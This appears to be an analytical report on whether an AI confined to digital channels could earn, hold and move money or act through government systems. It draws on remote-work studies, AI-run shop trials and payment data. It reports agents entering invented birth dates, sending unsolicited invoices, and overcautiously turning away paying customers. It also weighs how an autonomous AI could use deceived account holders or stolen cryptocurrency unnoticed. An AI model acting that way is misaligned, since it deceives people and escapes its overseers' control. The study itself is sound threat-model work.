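Employing people abroad takes more effort. GitLab has no local company in most of the 60 countries where it has workers, so it often hires through a professional employer organization, a firm that legally employs people who work for GitLab. It also engages some people as independent contractors, which can break local labor law. GitLab has set aside $0.9 million for such cases, less than a tenth of a percent of its annual revenue.

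GitLab's withdrawal from 22 countries suggests that the administrative burden is larger than that sum. Staples wrote that GitLab could not give everyone a good experience while operating in nearly 60 countries, and that it would leave countries where it had a handful of people or fewer. If it had five people in each of the 22, leaving would affect 110 people, or about 4 percent of the staff. A video call costs the same whether a country has one employee or a hundred, but the company has to follow each country's payroll, tax and employment rules however few people it employs there.

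GitLab's teams also meet in person for work that, according to the company's handbook, "cannot be easily done remotely", such as agreeing on a three-year plan, tackling a persistent problem or building trust after a team has hired many new people. People who can't travel may join by video, though the company prefers in-person attendance. GitLab's *Considerations for in-person interactions in a remote company* advises other all-remote companies to consider gathering their whole staff regularly.

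GitLab's employees spend only a few days together each year, but these meetings may still be important. The company's leaders, who have publicly championed remote work, consider them worth the airfare. It is unclear how well GitLab would work without the meetings, because it has not gone long without them in normal times.

### Why these companies sell software

Fully distributed companies cluster in software and services because their product is data. GitLab can deliver a new feature to customers in Singapore and Ohio without shipping anything physical. Delivering and supporting its product cost GitLab about 13 percent of revenue in the last fiscal year. A furniture maker whose managers worked from home would still have most of its costs in the factory.

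Software development is also relatively easy to manage remotely. GitLab divides the work into small pieces and tracks how many merge requests (proposed code changes) its developers complete. The count is a crude measure, since ten trivial changes score higher than one difficult one, but a manager in another country can also read the code. Nursing is harder to manage this way because a hospital can't check from a distance whether a nurse turned a patient gently.

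Programmers also had the advantage of having worked this way before GitLab existed. Open-source projects let outsiders improve their code, and GitLab does the same with much of its own. Users contributed more than 6,500 merge requests in 2025, and over 5,200 people have contributed since the project began. Few other industries get useful work from thousands of people they don't employ. GitLab acknowledges that accepting outside code also gives attackers a way in, and it has more than 120 security staff.

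Even the largest companies without offices are small compared with the biggest employers. GitLab claims to be the largest, but this can be true only if companies that keep some offices are excluded, since much bigger employers have more people working from home. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, roughly 800 times as many as GitLab. This gap is weak evidence of how large a company without offices could become, because the biggest employers mostly sell physical goods or care for people, and most large companies that could have done without offices already had them when good video calls arrived.

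### Experiments on working apart

GitLab's record doesn't show what it would have achieved with an office. Researchers have run better-controlled comparisons elsewhere, but mostly at companies that had offices.

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024), by Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang, reports a randomized trial at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. The trial covered 1,612 graduate employees in jobs such as engineering, marketing and finance. For six months, employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in every day. The resignation rate was 4.8 percent in the first group and 7.2 percent in the second. Performance reviews over the next two years showed no significant difference between the groups.

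The trial is strong evidence about working from home two days a week. Everyone still spent three days a week with colleagues, which was probably enough for new staff to learn the job and for teams to settle difficult matters in person.

US patent examiners who work from home offer a closer comparison to a company without offices. They originally had to live near enough to headquarters to come in regularly, but in 2012 the patent office began letting them live anywhere in the country. *Work-from-anywhere* (Choudhury, Foroughi and Larson, 2021) found that this raised their output by 4.4 percent, with no significant increase in work that had to be redone. The timing of each examiner's move depended partly on negotiations with the union, so the result is less likely to reflect the most productive people moving first.

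Both groups of examiners worked remotely, so the 4.4 percent gain measures the effect of being free to live elsewhere, not of leaving an office. That freedom may have led to the gain by giving examiners cheaper housing or a benefit they wanted to keep. Examiners also work mostly alone on separate applications, so their results do not show how well people can design a new product together at a distance.

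*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Longqi Yang and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the US during the first half of 2020. To separate the effects of remote work from those of the pandemic, it compared employees who had just started working from home with those who had already worked remotely. Company-wide remote work reduced by about a quarter the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups. Employees also had fewer live conversations and relied more on written messages.

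Yang and colleagues measured communication, not the quality of Microsoft's software, and they observed only the first few months of an abrupt move to remote work. A company that has always been distributed may do better. An engineer who can look up another team's plans in a handbook has less need to know someone on that team. GitLab gives this as one reason for writing things down, but nobody has tested it with the same methods.

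Other studies find clear productivity losses from working at home. In *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* (2023), David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Sumit Shinde randomly assigned new data-entry workers in Chennai, India, to work at home or in an office. Those at home were 18 percent less productive. About two thirds of the gap was present on the first day, and the rest appeared because office workers learned faster.

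Data entry involves almost nothing except handling data, so the task itself cannot explain the loss. The likely causes are the workers' surroundings, such as crowded homes and interruptions, and having no colleagues nearby. The result is a reason for caution about sending people home, but it is only weak evidence about how well software could do the same work, because household distractions would not affect an AI.

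Michael Gibbs, Friederike Mengel and Christoph Siemroth studied more than 10,000 skilled employees of an Asian IT services company in *Work from Home and Productivity* (2023). When the staff began working from home in 2020, they worked longer hours but produced slightly less, so output per hour fell by 8 to 19 percent. They spent more time on coordination, including meetings, and had less time to work without interruption. Some of the loss may have come from the pandemic, since parents with children at home did worse.

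When remote work reduces training, the effects can take years to appear. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), by Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, compared software engineers at a large American company. While the offices were open, engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received 22 percent more online comments on their code than those with distant teammates. The difference largely disappeared when the offices closed. Sitting together also led engineers to write less code, especially senior engineers, who did much of the teaching. Remote work can therefore raise output at first while junior staff learn less. A distributed company can avoid part of this problem by hiring people trained elsewhere, but that would not work if every company did it.

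Comparisons of remote and office workers can mislead because different kinds of people may take remote jobs. In *Working Remotely?* (2024), Emanuel and Harrington examined call-center staff at a large American retailer. Before the pandemic, remote staff answered 12 percent fewer calls per hour than office staff. Once everyone worked from home, a gap of 8 percent remained, so most of the original difference came from who had taken the remote jobs. However, call quality also fell among people who had previously worked in the office.

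The effects on output in these studies range from a loss of about a fifth to a small gain. People who work alone on tasks that others can check seem to lose little, but people learn less from colleagues and keep in touch less with other groups. None of the studies compares a company that never had an office with a similar one that did. A 10 percent loss is serious for a business deciding whether to rent an office, but the fact that the work got done in every case matters more for judging what people can accomplish with data alone.

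### Can an organization exist wholly online?

Supporters of remote work sometimes cite GitLab as proof that an organization can exist entirely online. It is very good evidence that a large company can coordinate its work without a shared workplace. Thousands of people who rarely meet have set prices, released a new version of the software every month for more than 14 years, and produced accounts that satisfy auditors and a stock exchange.

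GitLab's example is enough to show that a company can run without offices. Distributed companies that failed because their staff couldn't work together do not publish annual reports, so GitLab's success does not show how often the arrangement works. This weakens the case for recommending it to other companies.

The evidence on production is much weaker. GitLab can leave the physical work to others because its suppliers run data centers and its customers need nothing delivered by hand. Its example doesn't show that a distributed company could run a hospital or a cement plant. Such a company could own either and manage it remotely, but people on site would do the work, and managers would know only what they learned from those people and their instruments.

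Trust is harder to assess. GitLab's staff hire, promote and dismiss people they may have met only on a screen, which suggests that much of the trust a company needs can develop online. But those people have careers to protect, they occasionally meet in person, and the company can usually find out who they are. A digitally confined AI acting for itself would start with none of these advantages. The open-source contributors may be a better guide to its prospects, since GitLab can inspect a stranger's code before accepting it. That works for contributions that are easy to check, but much less well for a job that involves spending the company's money.

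GitLab also depends on people and institutions outside the network. It can sign contracts and hold $1.4 billion in cash and investments because Delaware recognizes it as a corporation, and Delaware law requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. A Delaware corporation can have no office and, in principle, give nearly all of its daily work to software, as the owners of a few AI-run businesses have tried to do, but it still needs at least one human director.

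## Earning, holding and moving money through digital channels

GitLab's customers pay it electronically, a bank holds the money, and the company pays staff in dozens of countries by bank transfer. All of this happens through computers, but in the name of a corporation with human directors. For a digitally confined AI, earning, holding and moving money present different obstacles. For example, it may be able to make a sale by exchanging only data but have no account to receive the payment.

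### A shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

Remote workers already earn a living through computers. Whether an AI can run a business that makes money depends on its skill, and companies began testing this with real customers in 2025.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early test in which Anthropic and Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, which they named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers through a messaging service. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop and charged it by the hour. They also acted as its wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

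The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount even though they were nearly all of its customers, and for a time it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. The steepest loss came from metal cubes, which had become popular in the office but which Claudius sold for less than it had paid.

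Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, one of the most useful changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

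Anthropic had also given Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A firm that uses copies of one AI to check one another can expect them to share weaknesses in the same way.

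The second phase is good evidence that an AI can handle stock and pricing, but weaker evidence that it can earn money by itself. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. Employees talked the agents out of a contract that would have broken a 1958 law against trading in onion futures, and out of hiring a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The two companies also provided the premises and many curious customers.

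Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, had to attract customers from the public. According to Good Morning America, it had sold about $2,000 worth of goods after spending around $15,000 on stock. Sales on that scale would not cover the monthly rent of $7,500, though new shops often start slowly and the unsold stock may still sell.

### Starting a business from nothing

On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 in capital per business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all 15 lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports a total loss of $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models.

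| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent very little. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 found customers, mostly for building-permit reports and same-day printed funeral programs, but it spent more on advertising than it earned from sales.

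Fable 5.2 lost money in its first three days, and few human founders make a profit that quickly. It might have nearly broken even if more of the people who clicked on its advertisements had bought something. About 1.7 percent of them did, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and roughly $1,640 in revenue, against costs of about $1,710. This estimate assumes that the extra orders would have cost nothing to fill, and it excludes computing costs.

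In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, imposed fewer rules. It gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. The models sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom bought anything. Computing cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what the models spent on their businesses. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered, and Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices.

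Starting with an existing product did not help much in an earlier and even shorter trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The agent took over a working phone app with 61 users. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, although the company was impressed by the agent's engineering. In these trials the agents could make something to sell fairly easily, but they had trouble getting strangers to notice and trust it.

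Simulations leave out most of that difficulty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), models run an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Its successor sold nothing in the test with real customers. The results are compatible because the simulated machine has a location and a full year to make money, but the simulation is a poor guide to what an agent could earn starting a business from scratch.

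Another way around the problem is to buy a business that already has customers. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought three small digital businesses and set up a network of agents to run them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one of them has risen 127.7 percent, while another is still 3 percent below its level at purchase and the third is too new to judge. These figures come from the company and cover revenue, not profit. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

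An agent can also ask for money. In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky reports that four AI agents raised $2,000 for charity in 30 days while sharing a chat room with human visitors. That is about $17 per agent per day. Donors may have given because they liked the cause or found the project amusing, and neither motive would support a business for long.

None of these agents earned money with only a network connection. In each case, a company either set up a way for the agent to receive payments or received them itself. Receiving payments is the part of earning that depends least on skill.

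### Why software cannot own a bank balance

A bank balance is the bank's promise to pay a customer, who must be a person or a legal entity such as a corporation. Before serving a customer, banks and other financial firms must verify the customer's identity through a *know-your-customer check*. The check is meant to keep out criminals and people under sanctions, and to leave a record of who was responsible if something goes wrong.

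American banks must collect a customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person, and verify the customer's identity. For a company, the bank normally must also identify someone who controls it and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. Companies can own other companies, but a bank that traces the ownership far enough should reach a person.

An AI could fill in every box on such a form, but it has no true answers of its own to enter. This difficulty came up in Andon Labs' test even though each business already had a bank account. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates when signing up for online services. Fable 5.2 refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help.

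The law is a more basic obstacle than the forms. Under current US law, software is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, take on legal obligations or bear liability, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law summarized in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*. If an agent's sales put $10,000 into an account, the money belongs to the account holder, who can switch off the agent and keep the money.

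This rule limits an AI's rights more than its abilities. A corporate treasurer doesn't own the company's money either, but can send millions of dollars of it around the world. An AI with the same login could do this too. But because the AI doesn't own the money, it cannot sue or appeal in its own name to get it back if a bank freezes the account.

### Accounts that agents can open

Some firms now sell bank accounts designed for agents. In April 2026 Meow, a San Francisco startup, launched a service that lets an agent form a company, obtain a tax number, open a business account, issue cards and send wires from a single typed instruction. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* reports that the agent can also complete the identity checks. Bottleneck Labs used Meow accounts for its seven agents.

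Meow's service automates the paperwork, but it still requires a person, because the passport number an agent submits has to belong to someone. By default, Meow's agents also can't move money on their own, because transfers are subject to limits and human approval. Amazon's cloud business has added similar budget and time limits to its own payment service for agents, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps*.

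The person or company that authorizes an agent will usually be liable for what the agent does with the money. Gamma Law expects courts to treat a payment that an agent makes under delegated authority as if the user had made it. Vague instructions are risky because a company could be bound by a contract that none of its employees had read.

It is less clear who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing or a malicious message redirects its spending. Visa, the card network, lists the merchant, the user, the model's developer and the operator of the agent's platform as possibilities, and notes that there may be no clear precedents yet. Customers and insurers will care which of them pays, but for the question of what an AI can hold by itself, it matters only that the AI is not on the list.

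An AI acting for itself would therefore need someone to hold an account for it, much as the North Korean programmers needed borrowed identities to get remote jobs. That person could be a willing partner or someone who had been deceived. Either could withdraw the whole balance, and the AI would have no legal way to recover it.

### Cryptocurrency and private keys

A program can hold and send cryptocurrency itself, without an account holder and without giving anyone a name. The balances are entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each balance is tied to an address, and the network lets any person or program with the address's private key, a long secret number, spend it.

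In practice, an AI holding the key to a cryptocurrency wallet is more like a person holding banknotes than one with a bank account. Anyone who copies the key can take all the coins, and no bank can reverse the transfer. The AI still has no legal title, so a court could award the coins to its operator or to a creditor. But to collect them, the court would need the key or someone it could force to hand it over.

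Many of the coins used for payments are *stablecoins*, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Their issuers have some of the control that banks have. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze tokens at a particular address, and it redeems USDC only for customers who have passed its identity checks. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this, but its price is much less stable.

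The holder also has to find sellers who will accept the coins. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents that can pay in stablecoins. A landlord or an electricity company will usually want dollars from a bank account. Exchanges convert between coins and dollars, but those that deal with banks generally have to check their customers' identities. Self-held cryptocurrency lets an AI hold money without a person behind it, but much of the problem of proving identity returns when the AI tries to spend it.

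### Bank transfers and payments by agents

Computers have taken over moving money more completely than earning or holding it. The Federal Reserve's Fedwire Funds Service, which banks use for large transfers, has in recent years moved more than $4 trillion on a typical business day. It moves more than the annual US GDP in less than two weeks, because the same money changes hands many times. The ACH network, which carries wages and household bills, handled 33.6 billion payments worth about $86 trillion in 2024.

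These transfers can be made directly through a computer, but only banks and a few other institutions can use Fedwire themselves. Everyone else has to ask a bank to make the transfer, and the bank can refuse, delay the payment or telephone to check that the request is real.

The payments by AI agents that can be counted are tiny in comparison. The best-known system is x402, a standard that lets software pay as part of a web request. When a program asks a server for data, for example, the server replies with a price. The program then sends a signed authorization, and a company called a facilitator checks it and records the payment on a blockchain.

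*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 payments worth $52.7 million between May 2025 and September 2026. Fedwire carries a similar number of transfers in a year. But the average x402 payment was 26 cents and the average Fedwire transfer is more than $5 million, so all the x402 payments together were worth about as much as ten average Fedwire transfers.

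Even this total overstates what agents paid, since ordinary scripts can also use x402. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, about half of the total. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents, depending on how strict a test Hodge used.

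The tests treat payments that vary in size as a sign of an agent, on the assumption that agents shop around while scripts buy the same thing repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that this could miss agents that use a single service. The true figure could well be higher, but cannot exceed the total that passed through x402, which is small by banking standards.

Visa's figure, from research with the data firm Artemis, is $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments up to April 21, 2026. It excludes test payments and wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busier. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to about 14 cents per payment. Most payments are probably a fraction of a cent, and a few large ones raise the average.

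### Why headline totals are far higher

The Miami Herald article repeats a claim that x402 had passed $600 million by early 2026, about 40 times Visa's figure. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger number for August alone, but explains why it has little to do with agents.

Bitquery, a blockchain data company, searched five blockchains and counted every payment that used the same kind of signed authorization as x402. Shops, trading venues and people moving savings also use this kind of authorization. In August, 88 percent of the money went through a single contract that transfers USDC from one blockchain to another, including one transfer of $10 million. The remaining payments totaled $317 million, including some from a trading venue and other business unrelated to agents.

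| Count | What it includes | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | All payments using the same kind of authorization, on five blockchains | August 2026 | $2.59 billion |
| Bitquery, without the largest contract | The same, minus transfers between blockchains through that contract | August 2026 | $317 million |
| Hodge | Payments through known x402 facilitators | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
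| Hodge, after screening | Likely purchases, by people's scripts or by agents | Same | $25.6 million |
| Visa | x402 payments without wash trades and tests | May 2025 to April 2026 | $15.0 million |
| Hodge, agents only | Payments that look like an agent's | May 2025 to September 2026 | $0.15 to $1.9 million |

The number of payments can be as misleading as the amount. On one blockchain, Bitquery found a wallet that had sent 13.2 million payments to the same address in 52 days. On another, a few hundred payers sent a few dozen recipients 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent, totaling about $57,000. These two patterns made up 83 percent of the payments Bitquery attributed to agents. Bitquery can't tell from the ledger whether an AI initiated any of them.

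Most sellers earn little from this trade. On Base, the blockchain where the x402 payment protocol is used most, the median seller received $2.50 in August. The ledger records only that money moved. According to EconoTimes, a separate study of 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, found that payment totals are little evidence that sellers delivered anything.

The x402 figures leave out purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as booking a flight, which may add up to much more. Visa distinguishes these purchases from small payments between programs. They usually go through a card and look like any other online purchase, so they are hard to count. The advertising that Fable 5.2 bought for its businesses would not appear in any of these totals either. The figures therefore show that AI agents have barely begun to trade with one another on public blockchains, but they are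 little help in estimating how much company money AI already helps to spend.

### What thieves can do with $6.3 billion

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The theft is the largest recent demonstration of how much money people can move remotely, at about 120 times the value of all the x402 payments that Hodge counted. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI holds North Korea responsible.

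The theft is strong evidence that money can be moved digitally, because nobody had to carry anything out of a vault. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could do the same, because the thieves had government backing. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation found they had also prepared for months.

Stealing from a bank remotely is harder than stealing cryptocurrency because more people can intervene, while no bank can reverse a completed blockchain transfer. In 2016, thieves ordered transfers of almost $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Banks blocked most of the orders and recovered some of the rest, but the thieves got about $81 million.

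Thieves who hold the keys to stolen coins still have to exchange the coins for something useful. The ledger is public, so investigators can follow the coins between addresses and warn exchanges not to accept them. Issuers can freeze stablecoins. Dealers willing to handle stolen money take a share of it and may be arrested. A seller of computers or buildings will usually ask where a very large payment came from.

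These limits are weaker in practice than they sound, because stolen money can be traced without being stopped. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea for that as well. Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that less than 4 percent of the money had been frozen and that more than a quarter could no longer be traced.

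North Korea has advantages that an AI acting for itself would lack. It can protect its hackers from arrest, send trusted people abroad to exchange the money, and buy goods as a government. An AI would depend on strangers for all of this, and they could cheat or report it. But it would have no living expenses apart from computing, and could leave the coins untouched for years.

Large amounts of stolen money are also harder to spend unnoticed. Exchanging $6.3 billion without attracting attention is probably impossible, but paying many people small sums for ordinary work is much easier to hide. A thief who spent only 1 percent of the Binance money would spend $63 million, more than the total value of all the x402 payments in Hodge's count.

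## Government decisions made through digital systems

Governments also do much of their work through computers, but an official decision takes effect only if someone with the legal authority makes it and other people act on it. A court can handle an entire eviction case through computers if the landlord files the papers online and the judge hears both sides by video and signs the order electronically. The order is valid because the law gives the judge, not the technician who runs the video system, the authority to issue it. If the tenant refuses to leave, an officer still has to go to the home to enforce it.

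Statistics on digital government are almost entirely about how cases are handled. Handling a case usually goes together with having the authority to decide it and having the decision obeyed, so evidence of one of these is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

### What the scores count

The United Nations scores countries on digital government from 0 to 1 every two years. The world average rose from 0.638 in 2024 to 0.668 in 2026, and 151 of 194 countries are now in the top two of four groups, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026).

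These scores average measures of online services, telecommunications and human capital, according to the United Nations' *Global Trends in E-Government* (2024). A country can therefore rise in the ranking because mobile data has become more affordable, even if its online services have not improved. South Korea had a perfect online services score in 2024 but ranked fourth. It ranks first in 2026 despite a lower online services score, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026).

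The United Nations E-Government Survey 2024 checked whether each country offered 25 common services online, and the average country offered 18. But a service could count even if people could only start the process online. Of 193 countries, 177 let people register a business at least partly online, but only about half let them complete the process there. About a quarter let people complete applications online for benefits such as child support and unemployment pay. The United Nations concluded that in most cases people still had to appear in person to finish.

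The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that 47 percent of central government services had no digital pathway. A few months earlier, the UN had given Britain 0.95 out of 1 for online services. The results differ because the UN looks at common services and the quality of government websites, while the review counted about 780 services listed on GOV.UK, the government's main website, and gave them equal weight. A license that a few hundred firms need therefore counts as much as income tax.

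Counting transactions would probably give a higher digital share. The agency that licenses British drivers and vehicles completes 95 million digital transactions a year and receives about 45,000 letters a day, or roughly 11 million a year, counting only working days. The review's figure for the health service is less useful. Its summary gives 45 percent as the share of services without a digital pathway, but the footnote gives it as the share of hospital and specialist care providers that do have an online patient portal.

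A public service that takes applications online may still need staff to process them manually. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the details into several older systems. The review calls this a "digital veneer". It is a serious fault in a public service but a small obstacle to a digitally confined AI, which could do the retyping if it had a login. The 45,000 letters are a bigger obstacle, because someone has to open and scan them first.

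Some of the remaining obstacles are legal. Registering a death in Britain typically involves going to a register office in person, and a business that wants a new vehicle operating license has to advertise in a printed local newspaper. A digitally confined AI could buy the advertisement but could not attend the register office.

None of these scores shows who makes the decisions. According to Xinhua, the 2026 survey predicts that AI will coordinate more administrative work but states that public officials must remain responsible for decisions. That division may already be less clear in practice. A survey of 60 economies described in the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* found that officials often use AI informally and for individual tasks, and that access to AI is spreading faster than official guidance. An official who pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot and signs the letter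 it drafts still has authority over the decision, but the AI may have done most of the deciding.

### Estonia

Estonia is the usual example of a state that runs online. According to the UK government, 99 percent of Estonia's government services have an online option. Estonia achieved this by changing the law as well as building software.

Since 2002, Estonia has issued identity cards with a chip. The holder uses one secret code to log in and another to sign documents. A law passed in 2000 gives these digital signatures the same force as handwritten ones, and European Union rules now do the same in all member states for signatures that meet the EU's strictest standard. An Estonian can therefore sign a contract or a tax return from anywhere.

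The signature proves that someone used the card and the right code, but not that the cardholder did. An AI agent with access to the card and code could sign a lease, and the lease would name the cardholder as the tenant. This is one argument for Estonia's plan to give agents their own ID numbers.

Estonian agencies keep separate databases and exchange data through a system called X-Road. When one agency needs a fact that another holds, its software sends a signed and encrypted request, and both agencies keep a record. After a birth, for example, the benefits office's software finds the birth in the population register, works out what the family is due and sends the parents an offer to confirm, so they don't have to prove the birth to the office. Nearly the whole decision can be made through a computer in such a case.

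Estonians can also vote online, and just over half of the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast this way. A relative could watch someone vote at home, which a polling booth prevents, so the rules let people vote online again, with only the last vote counting, or replace their online vote with a paper one on election day. This helps only if the voter can get away from the relative before voting closes.

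Some steps still have to be done in person. Getting a digital identity normally starts with an office visit, because applicants for an identity card have to give their fingerprints in person. Couples can apply online to marry, but they have to appear before an official for the marriage itself. Since 2020, notaries have been able to complete most other transactions by video, including land sales, but they still have to confirm who the parties are and that they understand what they are signing.

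The state can also withdraw a digital identity remotely. In November 2017, after researchers found a flaw in the chips, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them, which many did from home. An AI that relied on a borrowed card could no longer sign once the holder reported the card or officials revoked it.

### Remote parliaments and courts

Parliaments and courts had to move online within weeks in 2020, whereas Estonia had years to prepare its services. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, found that by the end of 2020 about a third of parliaments had held a full sitting wholly or partly online, and about two thirds had held a committee meeting that way.

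| Body | What it did remotely | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Voted by email from March 2020 | Returned to voting in person |
| UK House of Commons | Voted online in May 2020 and let members speak by video until July 2021 | Dropped both |
| US House of Representatives | Let absent members vote through a colleague from May 2020 | Ended this in January 2023 |
| Canadian House of Commons | Voted by phone app from March 2021 | Made remote voting permanent in June 2023 |
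| US Supreme Court | Heard arguments by telephone from May 2020 to May 2021 | Returned to the courtroom but kept live audio |
| Texas courts | Held 1.1 million remote proceedings from March 2020 to February 2021 | Kept video hearings as an option |

The technology for remote voting could be very simple. In the European Parliament's first remote vote, on March 26, 2020, members received a ballot by email, printed and signed it, and emailed back a scan or photograph. They approved an emergency spending measure by 683 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

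The two chambers that dropped remote voting most decisively had working systems and ended them for political reasons. The British government let the Commons' arrangement lapse after a few weeks, and on June 2 hundreds of members stood in a widely spaced line to vote in person. In the US House, a new Republican majority ended proxy voting. The US system was only partly remote, because a colleague in the chamber had to cast each absent member's vote, following written instructions. One member could vote on behalf of up to ten others.

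Proxy voting also led to a legal dispute over whether voting from elsewhere counted, although everyone agreed on how House members had voted. The US Constitution requires a majority of the House to be present to do business, and when the 435-seat House passed a large spending law in December 2022, only 201 members were in the chamber. A federal judge in Texas ruled in 2024 that the House had lacked a quorum and blocked part of the law from applying to the state. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2025.

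In February 2022, one lawmaker's mistake decided the outcome of a vote on a labor reform in Spain's parliament. Alberto Casero, an opposition member who was ill at home, voted by computer for the reform, which his party opposed. He then went to parliament to correct the vote, but the speaker did not let him, and the reform passed by 175 votes to 174. His vote had full legal force because it came through the authorized channel. Parliaments that allow remote voting therefore have to protect each member's login about as carefully as the chamber itself.

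Courts moved hearings online more easily than trials. Judges can settle a scheduling dispute or a point of law by video, but England and Wales stopped new jury trials in March 2020 and restarted them in person two months later, with jurors spread across several rooms. A Texas court, however, held a jury trial by video that August for a speeding offense.

A survey of government services would count a hearing completed by video as successfully digital, even though its outcome may differ from that of a hearing held in person. Shari Diamond and colleagues studied bail hearings in Chicago's Cook County, which began showing defendants to judges by closed-circuit television in 1999. Average bail rose by 51 percent for offenses moved to video and did not change significantly for offenses still heard in person. The county's equipment was poor and modern video is better, so the size of the effect may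 not carry over.

These examples show that people who already hold office can debate, vote and give judgment from home. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent that holds no office could do. A member of parliament can vote by app because voters elected that member, and a judge's order binds people the judge has never met because the law gives the judge that authority. Canada's voting app checks the member's face before it accepts a vote.

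### The US Treasury's payment systems

In early 2025, a dispute arose over who may use a US Treasury system through which most of the federal government's money passes. Judge Jeannette Vargas found in *Opinion and Order* (2025) that the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes 87.8 percent of federal payments, or more than 1.2 billion payments a year, worth $5.46 trillion. These include Social Security benefits and grants to the states.

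The bureau handles these payments but mostly does not decide on them. The agency that owes the money, such as the Social Security Administration, sends a file listing the payments. The bureau checks it for signs of error or fraud and reports any problems. The agency then decides whether to certify the file, and the bureau makes the certified payments. Someone who controlled the bureau's computers might be able to stop or alter payments without legal authority to decide who should receive them.

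On January 20, 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. The order required agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Within days the Treasury had a two-person DOGE team, and the Treasury secretary approved a plan for their access.

Thomas Krause, the team's leader, was also the chief executive of a large software company. The Treasury first appointed him as an unpaid consultant, which legally barred him from managing staff or making final decisions on policy. Three weeks later it moved him to a temporary political appointment, and he took over the duties of the official who oversees the bureau. He could look at the payment systems only over the shoulder of someone with access.

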